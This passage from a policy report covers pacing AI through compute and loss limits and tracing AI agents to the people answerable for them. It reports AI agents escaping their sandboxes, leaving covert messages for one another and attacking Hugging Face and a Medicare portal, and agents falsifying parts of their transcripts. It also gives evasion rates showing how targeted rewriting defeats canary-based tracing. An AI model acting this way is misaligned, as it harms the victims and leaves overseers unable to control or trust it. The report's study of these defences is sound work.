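A cheat with 16 chips could get there sooner by training for a year instead of 90 days. With sixfold annual gains, those chips would be sufficient in about three and a half years. The draft treaty's limits on research are meant to slow these gains. Cutting a legal threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, makes up for about 15 months of gains at that rate, after which legislators would have to cut it again.

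The numbers might fall more slowly for small clusters, because many new algorithms help most in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If real techniques behave like this, someone with 150 chips would get only part of the gains that companies measure on huge clusters. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

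The table also includes only the compute used in a model's final training run. Companies run many experiments before that, so a hidden project that had to invent its own algorithms would need far more chips than the table suggests. A project that could copy existing algorithms could skip most of those experiments.

### Plan A and the hidden project

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to pace AI. The plan calls for developers to make advances in algorithms public, so everyone could copy the best ones. As backslashN summarises the reasoning, this would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. The monitored projects would then have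 to make enough progress before smaller, unmonitored clusters became dangerous.

The arithmetic above gives a rough idea of how long they would have. Suppose a dangerous capability takes *N* chips today, the largest hidden cluster has *n*, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. The hidden cluster can reach that capability after

*T* = ln(*N*/*n*) / ln *g* years.

If *N* is 32,000, *n* is 1,000 and *g* is 6, *T* is about 1.9 years. Planners who thought the capability took 320,000 chips would have expected 3.2 years. Overestimating the compute that frontier models need by a factor of ten would therefore leave them with 15 months less than they expected. The user backslashN feared that unmonitored compute might already be close to dangerous. Another commenter in the thread concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

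Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that McCandlish's statement covers *most* Claude models, and that the most dangerous capabilities may still need the largest runs. He suspects that Anthropic's strongest line, Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10²⁶, and this year's better methods cut that by a factor of three, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it and more to match Fable 5.2. He expects the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 to take about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, or about 480,000 H100s running for 90 days. These are an outsider's guesses, and even if they are right, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could match the new model after about 3.4 years of sixfold annual gains. Counting compute would therefore work for longer, but not indefinitely.

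The possible size of a hidden cluster depends partly on how many chips are already missing from the records. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. After a year of sixfold gains, even 10,000 chips would be enough for a run that now takes 32,000, if they were as fast as H100s and one owner could gather them in one place. The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips, though, and could declare them under a treaty. Inspectors would have to find the chips that a government chose not to declare or did not know about.

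A hidden project also needs chips to use its model after training it. The compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run more than 11,000 times as many copies of a model as 150 H100s could, regardless of how many copies one chip can run. If the main danger is a huge workforce of AI agents doing research or attacking computer networks, counting chips will still show who could have one. Counting chips gives much less protection if a single copy could help someone design a biological weapon.

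### Measuring the model instead of the chips

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers base limits on *pretraining loss*, which is closer to capability than compute is. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, so better models have lower losses. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and the model's loss is the average over a long test text.

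Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At the rate METR measured, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

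OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on training limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought loss was a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

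Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's in return, but he raised three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that a model can improve greatly after pretraining while its loss stays the same. On a scale that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and OpenAI's later model o3 scores 149, yet their losses are almost identical, at 0.904 and 0.902. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

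Kaplan also worries that companies could easily make their pretraining losses look worse. Customers pay for what the finished model can do, not for its pretraining loss. A developer could raise the loss by changing how it ends pretraining, or by training the model partly on a different task, without weakening the final product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether a subtler change was cheating or ordinary research.

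The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A mistake in setting the rewards can teach a model to seek a high score by any means. In Anthropic's automated tests for bad behaviour, where a lower score is better, four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He also concedes that better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This was OpenAI's main reason for worrying about pretraining, and the evidence from the two companies is not enough to show which danger is greater.

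Companies are also hard to compare. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Davidmanheim warns that their losses per token are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. They are more concerned that companies would keep improving their algorithms while a limit was in force, building up unused improvements. A company that broke the limit, or a spy who stole the improvements, could then advance very quickly. They would still support the limit as it stands, because it would slow development and create a standard that people could improve.

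Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work on site. This is a sensible way to pace companies that cooperate. But nobody can measure a model's loss without access to the model, and an inspector first has to know it exists. Chips use electricity and their sales leave records, so governments can look for them without the owner's help.

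### Accounting for what the chips do

Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. On this view, an auditor should count all the compute a company uses to make AI more capable, not only its largest training run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, supports this approach. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is under half once the growth in research compute is included. He uses a model in which the speed of progress in algorithms is proportional to

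(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its compute devoted to improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. If labour and total compute stayed the same, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would continue at about 58% of its former speed. Efficiency would then grow about 2.8-fold a year instead of sixfold, and the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in the earlier example would need 3.3 years instead of 1.9. Limits on research compute could therefore slow hidden projects as well as the leading companies, provided that most of the progress comes from companies that obey the limits.

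Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, each company would log every job its chips ran, including the type of chip, the hours used, the model and the data. It would then publish how much of its compute went to improving capabilities and how much to other work, such as serving customers. This requires a definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that still works when companies relabel their research to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up.

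Anthropic has begun to publish this kind of information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check the figures.

Dean and Larsen do not think basic logs would hold up against a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 could misreport the work of about 100,000 H100s. That is more than three times what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs, so to rule out a secret run, auditors would have to look for the run itself as well as check the totals.

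## Can an action be traced to an AI agent and to someone answerable?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company shut them out but did not learn for another week that they belonged to OpenAI. A count of chips would have shown that OpenAI could run thousands of agents at once, but not that these agents were OpenAI's.

OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the attack was an unintended by-product of the models trying to pass the test.

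Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. But its staff could not tell which model the intruding agents ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

OpenAI had records of the agents' work but had not connected them with the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on the day of the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was among those affected. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. OpenAI realised that it was the source only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attackers had used them.

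When an AI agent breaks into a system, the victim sees its actions, its network traffic and the accounts it used. The vendor hosting the model has logs that link each session to a customer's account, but does not know which session to examine. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap.

An earlier incident had taken much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, taken from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that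 runs Medicare. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for its handling of the response. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

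Hugging Face knew about an attack but could not identify the attacker, and better tracing could have helped it within hours. Services Australia seems not to have known there was anything to investigate until OpenAI wrote to it, so better tracing would have helped only if somebody had noticed something odd in the portal's logs. OpenAI knew whose agent it was by 12 August, but failed to report it for another 29 days.

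### What there is to identify

The question "Whose agent was it?" can have several correct answers, because a model, a running copy of it, the operator who deployed that copy and the person the copy represents are all distinct.

| What to identify | Question | Answer in the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which trained system chose the action? | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol |
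| Running copy | Which session, with its own task and memory? | About 700 agents |
| Operator | Who deployed the agent and gave it its tools? | OpenAI |
| Person represented | On whose behalf was it acting? | No outside customer, because the agents were taking an internal test |

Knowing which model was involved may not reveal who is answerable, because thousands of businesses can deploy the same model. Knowing the company may not reveal which agent acted, because one travel company can run agents for thousands of customers. A developer who knows that a model is at fault can retrain it, and an operator who knows which copy is misbehaving can stop it, but a victim seeking compensation needs to find a person or company able to pay.

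The running copy is the hardest to identify. The agent that started the message board used in the attack called itself PHASEONE10841. It later handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which also called itself PHASEONE but used a different ending to distinguish itself. This successor gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which passed work on again. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. An investigator could count 700 attackers, a few coordinators with many helpers, or only two models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

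*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates why this matters to a court with a hypothetical case set in 2030. A householder asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection. The assistant and its 17 copies might count as one agent, since they began as identical software, or as 18, since each had its own task and memory.

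The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick identity* identifies an AI agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need thick identity because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. If a court could take money or computing power away from an agent that broke the law, a capable agent would have a reason to obey the law, but only if the penalty fell on the right agent.

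The proposed solution is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or *A-corp*, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and defend itself in court. Its owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant limited powers to other AIs. To solve the problem of thin identity, a contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate, so anyone could trace it to the owner.

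Thick identity is supposed to follow from ownership. An A-corp would own the money and computing power its managers needed, and a manager that shared control with an AI that had different goals could lose all of it. Managers would therefore have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents, however many copies they contain.

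The Hugging Face attack gives some support to their view of punishment. When agents on the message board had little budget left, others persuaded them to run experiments for the group's benefit, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test. Threatening to delete one of these copies would not have had much effect. To work, a penalty would have needed to affect whatever the group was trying to achieve.

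However, an A-corp's certificate is needed only when an action depends on legal recognition. A lender can turn down a loan application that has no certificate, but an intruder can exploit a server's security hole without one. An owner could also set up an A-corp with $1,000 in it and let it do $1 million of damage. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but a victim would have to prove that they could have. The A-corp therefore looks more useful for trade between agents than for break-ins. Even for trade, Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, so legislators would have to require it.

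### Credentials that an agent carries

An A-corp's certificate is one version of a more general method, in which an agent carries digitally signed proof of who gave it authority and for what. The signer uses their secret key to sign the proof, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the proof.

Suppose a traveller wants an agent to buy a flight.

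1. A bank or another trusted issuer checks who the traveller is and signs a credential for her public key.
2. She signs a statement that names the agent's key and lets it spend up to $800 on a flight before Friday.
3. The agent hands the search to a helper agent. It signs a narrower statement, which lets the helper look up fares until six o'clock but not buy anything.
4. The helper signs each request it sends to the airline and attaches the credential and both statements.
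5. The airline checks every signature, the limits and the expiry times, and asks whether anyone has cancelled the permissions. If everything is in order, it answers the request and keeps a record of the chain.

If *P*₁ is the set of actions that the first statement allows, *P*₂ the set that the next one allows, and so on, the last agent in the chain may do only what all of them allow:

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

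The traveller authorised a purchase, but the helper cannot buy a ticket because the statement it carries does not include buying. If the helper starts sending the airline thousands of requests a minute, the airline can block it at once and use the chain to find whom to contact. The identifier that Chan and colleagues propose for each running copy would show which copy made a request. Signed delegation adds evidence of who authorised it.

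The traveller's credential could contain a pseudonym that only the issuer can link to her, so the airline would not have to learn her name. Somebody would then have to decide who may order the issuer to identify her.

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed the request, but not that the traveller wanted it. A web page might contain hidden instructions that trick her agent into buying a different ticket, and the agent would sign that purchase like any other. The airline would trace the purchase to a traveller who had done nothing wrong. She could still cancel the agent's permission, and the $800 limit would cap her loss.

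The method also depends on the operator wanting to use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have had no credentials to present, since OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and had no reason to issue any. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching a subject on public websites, so OpenAI could have given it credentials. If the agent had presented them during the break-in, anyone who read the portal's logs could have identified OpenAI on 19 June.

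### Asking the vendor

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents that carry no credentials. The victim, or an authorised body acting for the victim, puts a distinctive signal, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it. If the agent uses a hosted model, the canary usually passes into the model vendor's logs, where the vendor can look for it.

Take a company that receives thousands of abusive messages from an unknown agent.

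1. A police unit or the messaging platform's abuse team replies to the agent and includes a made-up reference number, such as RMA-7T4Q19. It notes the exact time.
2. It sends the number and a short period around that time to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that period. Other customers' conversations stay with the vendor.
4. A vendor that finds the number knows which session read it and which account paid for the session. It can warn the customer, stop the agent, or give the account details to investigators who have the legal authority to demand them.

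The work in step 3 depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the vendor's archive. If the agent does not accept messages, investigators have to guess where it will go next and leave the signal there. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing.

In tests where the operator was not trying to hide, the method recovered every reference number that Chocron and colleagues put into a conversation and every random code they put into a server's replies during hacking exercises. The main difficulty was getting the code to the model. Ordinary software may strip hidden text from a web page before the model reads it, so file names and visible text were better places for the code.

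A malicious operator can filter and rewrite everything that reaches the model, which easily destroys a reference number. For these cases the paper uses signals in a text's meaning or style, such as a caller's mood, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a page. Many innocent conversations involve an angry caller, so one such signal can't identify anyone, and investigators choose a secret combination instead. In the tests on conversations, there were 30 signals to choose from, which gives 142,506 different sets of five. The vendor reports a match if a session contains enough of the chosen set, for example three of the five.

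The researchers tested this on conversations written by a language model, on real web pages, and on an agent attempting 15 hacking exercises. The table gives the results with five signals, of which the vendor required three for a match in conversations and four in the other two settings. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knew the full list of possible signals and altered every one it found, but did not know which five the investigators had picked.

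| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing alone did little harm to the method on web pages, which express their purpose in headings, menus and body text. Conversations carry each signal in fewer places, and targeted rewriting defeated the method in about four cases out of five. When the vendor used nine signals, it found 84.7% of the rewritten conversations. The rewriting had also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers, a loss that will make a scammer's agent less effective.

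An operator who also knows how many signals a match requires can drop any session that contains that many signals from the full list. This prevents a match but also discards innocent traffic, which at the settings Chocron and colleagues selected amounted to 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions. Those losses would ruin a scammer who depends on talking to large numbers of people, but a spy with one valuable target might be willing to wait.

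The last column of the table matters most to innocent customers. If 100,000 conversations were active in the period searched, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 wrong candidates. Requiring six of nine signals for a match lowered the rate to 0.2%, or 200 wrong candidates, but the vendor found only 79% of the marked conversations. An investigator who could reach the agent twice might repeat the test with new signals. If the errors in the two tests were independent, about 0.4 wrong candidates would remain on average, and the right conversation would pass both tests 62% of the time. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list for a vendor's staff to review, and a vendor that suspended every account on it would punish many innocent customers.

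The experiments behind these figures used fairly small models and did not search any vendor's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text and may have inflated the results.

Hugging Face's case might have been one of the easier ones, because OpenAI was not trying to hide its agents. The method also works without a planted code, using any passage the agent has read that is long enough and appears in no other session from the period. On the first day, Hugging Face could have sent the large vendors an unusual file name or error message from its own systems.

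That would have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. It also assumes that the records are accurate, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest. That is a bigger assumption when the vendor is also the operator, as OpenAI was, because answering the request could expose it to a lawsuit.

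### Agents that neither method reaches

Anyone with enough computing power can download a model and run an agent privately, in which case no vendor has logs to search and nobody can make the operator attach credentials. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their method. They argue that serious criminals still use hosted models because these are more capable and easier to use. For example, a suspected Chinese state group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets, and one person used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies.

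That may not last once vendors start tracing their customers, because the people with the most to hide would have a new reason to leave. Hugging Face's investigation shows that downloadable models can already do demanding security work. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the logs contained real attack code, so the company's staff used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines. If downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's paper estimated, vendors could trace the use of a new capability for about that long before criminals could get it elsewhere.

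Stolen credentials cause a different problem by making a trace lead to the wrong person. The agents in the July attack found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. They also took over a sandbox that another customer had rented from a cloud company and ran code from it. An investigator who followed the account or the network address would have found another victim. Short-lived keys, or keys that never leave a secure chip, are harder to steal, but an intruder who controls the machine can often use a key without copying it.

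Some agents pass as ordinary users of a shop or forum because they work through a person's browser, logged in to that person's accounts. If the agent relies on a hosted model, the vendor could still trace it, but the victim first has to suspect that something is wrong and ask. A victim who believes she has been talking to a widower for three months has no reason to plant a reference number in her messages.

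The separate channels for agents that Chan and colleagues proposed would probably not help here, because an agent that can break into a government portal is unlikely to need a special channel to fill in a form.

### Refusing the agent or limiting the action

Supporters of credentials can reply that tracing does not have to reach every agent. A bank could refuse any agent that cannot show who authorised it, so a criminal's private agent could not open an account however well it hid its origin. This works best for services that already check identity. A bank already asks its human customers for documents, so they would lose little extra privacy if it asked the same of their agents.

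Keeping out unsigned agents works badly on the open web. A forum that cannot tell an agent from a person can do it only by asking everyone for credentials. Someone hiding from a violent partner, an employee reporting a crime by her employer, or a dissident in a dictatorship may then have to choose between staying silent and leaving a record. Pseudonyms help only if these people trust the issuer and everyone who can pressure it. These risks are a reason to follow Chan and colleagues and not shut out every agent that lacks an identifier.

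A service can also limit what any visitor can do without identifying them. The agent in the Medicare case found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. Fixing that fault stops any intruder, human or AI, from using it. Hugging Face also closed the two weaknesses that had let a malicious dataset run code on its machines.

Limits of this kind also burden honest people, such as house buyers whose bank delays large transfers by a day. Limits per account are ineffective against large numbers of agents. If a forum allows each account ten posts an hour, 700 agents with an account each can publish 7,000 an hour. The forum could require a small deposit from every new account and keep it if the account misbehaved. That would provide some compensation without exposing anyone's identity, but it would exclude people who cannot pay,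 and the deposit might be far smaller than the harm.

Tracing and limits on actions therefore suit different kinds of harm. A service may reasonably let an agent stay anonymous if it can do at most $50 of damage. But a company will want to know who is answerable for an agent before giving it access that would let it empty the company's bank account.

### The state of standards

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by an international group of experts, describes frameworks for identifying agents as being at an early stage. Some of the parts they need predate the current generation of agents. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for recording who is acting for whom in an access token (a digital pass to an online service). A 2024 standard covers signing individual web requests. The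 IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has been building on the signing standard so that automated visitors can identify themselves to websites, and work on agents was still in progress at the IETF's 127th meeting in November 2026.

Engineers can agree on a signature format more easily than companies and governments can agree on what a signature commits anyone to. An airline dealing with a traveller's agent, for example, needs to know which issuers in other countries check identities properly, how quickly a cancelled permission stops working, and whether the traveller, the operator or the developer pays when the agent exceeds its authority.

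To trace actions through vendors, the vendors would have to agree on what to log, how long to keep the logs, how to search them, which authorised bodies can make requests, and how strong a match must be before they suspend a customer. Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor and ask it to step in.

Vendors also need a reliable way to reach victims. OpenAI's warning about Medicare went to an inbox for tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia opened it. Without any new cryptography, each large vendor and government agency could have a contact available around the clock, and vendors could have a deadline for reporting a breach once they know about it.

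## Do the tools make one dominant power more likely or more dangerous?

Tracing agents and counting chips both produce records, and whoever controls the records gains some power over the people in them. The made-up payoffs that favoured building the tools in all three futures didn't account for this. For a singleton, the payoff was 1 with the tools and 0 without them. That small benefit is plausible for a world republic whose courts use the tools to check officials, but critics warn that a dictatorship could use the same records against its opponents.

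### If a tyrant inherits the tools

Suppose the tools would make a bad singleton better at repression, so that the payoff of building them in that future falls from 1 to −3. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | Singleton | Multipolar world | Coordinated governance | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build the tools | −3 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Do not build them | 0 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Building no longer dominates, because it does worse than not building in one future, where its regret is 3 (the gap between −3 and 0). The regret of not building is at most 2, so not building is now the better choice under the minimax regret rule.

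Building is no longer a dominant strategy if the singleton payoff is even slightly below 0. It remains the minimax choice unless that payoff falls below −2. Someone who thinks the tools would make a tyranny slightly worse can therefore still argue for building on minimax grounds, but can't claim that building is better whatever happens. Splitting the singleton column into good and bad singletons would not restore dominance, because a negative payoff in one column is enough to rule it out.

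Building the tools might still be better on average. If a singleton has a 20% chance, a multipolar world 60% and coordinated governance 20%, the average value is 5.0 for building and 4.6 for not building. Building keeps the higher average until the chance of a singleton reaches about 29%, if the other two futures stay in the same proportion to each other. But this comparison requires estimates of these chances, and the robustness argument was appealing because it didn't need them.

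### If building changes the odds

As in the earlier example with two futures, building can be the worse choice with all three if it makes a singleton more likely. With the original payoffs and the chances just given, not building is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 8, or 4.6, and building is worth 5.8 if it doesn't change the chances. Suppose instead that building moves a probability *x* from the multipolar world to the singleton, perhaps because one government learns where everybody else's chips are. Building is then worth 5.8 − 5*x*, which falls to 4.6 when *x* is 0.24. Building is therefore the worse choice once the chance of a singleton passes 44%, even though it has the higher payoff in every future.

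Dominance reasoning compares the options within each column, so it misses any harm an option does by making a worse column more likely. A student could use it to justify skipping revision, since revising wastes an evening if she is going to pass and also if she is going to fail. The argument is invalid because revising affects whether she passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on rational choice describes the states in a decision as outside the decision-maker's control. If building the tools affects who ends up in charge, the three futures are not states in this sense, and each payoff has to be weighted by the chance of that future given the choice to build or not.

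The two problems are much worse together. Let the singleton payoff be −3 again, and suppose that building also moves a probability *y* from the multipolar world to coordinated governance. The average advantage of building is then

0.4 − 9*x* + 4*y*.

If *y* is zero, building becomes the worse choice once *x* passes about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 24 under the original payoffs. Beyond that, the chance of a treaty would have to rise by 2.25 points to offset each further point of risk. *x* could also be negative, because rivals who can check on each other have less reason to race for supremacy. Nobody has measured either number, but current and proposed designs show who would hold the records and what they could do with them.

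### A list of every exported chip

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the bills needed. The Act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but on 4 December congressional leaders had not yet released the final package.

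*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the text from June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose among site audits, statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and electronic location checks. It could also record where each exported chip is and who is using it, and require anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips to supply that information.

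In an electronic check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the reply came from at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further from the server, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key to a machine nearer the server.

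Nvidia's tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, relies on signal delays and other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Commerce Department audits use its records. That is small compared with the 1.74 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone.

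Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to place a chip in a country, but not in a particular building. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Human inspectors can notice things that location checks can't. According to Huang, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 because Nvidia got the impression during inspections of Megaspeed's data centres that the company did not want anyone to look inside some of the boxes.

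Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which might give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

By itself, a list of chip locations gives the American government limited power. An official could use it to cut off a company's future supplies or press its host government to act, but not to stop a computation. The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area. The text also does not apply to chips inside the United States, so an American president would gain little from it against domestic opponents.

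However, the text does not forbid kill switches. It leaves the department's other powers over exports in place and directs it to look for improvements within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use". The department could then require better mechanisms in chips exported later. The text also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the chips, so the first checks may well be software, which is quick to introduce but also easier to repurpose.

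The list would also be one-sided, because American officials would know where the advanced American chips abroad were and who was using them, while no other government would get a matching list for the United States. In the payoff table's terms, this seems more likely to help one power get ahead than to help equals keep a treaty, though it would fall far short of giving that power supremacy. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that when the three bills first moved towards the defence bill in July, China's embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology.

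### The dispute over back doors

China had already questioned whether it could trust American chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator was concerned about back doors, hidden features that would let someone else track or control the chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips.

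A few days after Nvidia said its chips had no back doors, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that they should not have back doors or kill switches. He said a control built into the hardware is a permanent weakness, because nobody can ensure that only the right people will use it. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws. He accepted features like a phone's remote lock, which are optional and controlled by the owner. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy likewise argues that the Chip Security Act could create new weaknesses in American chips.

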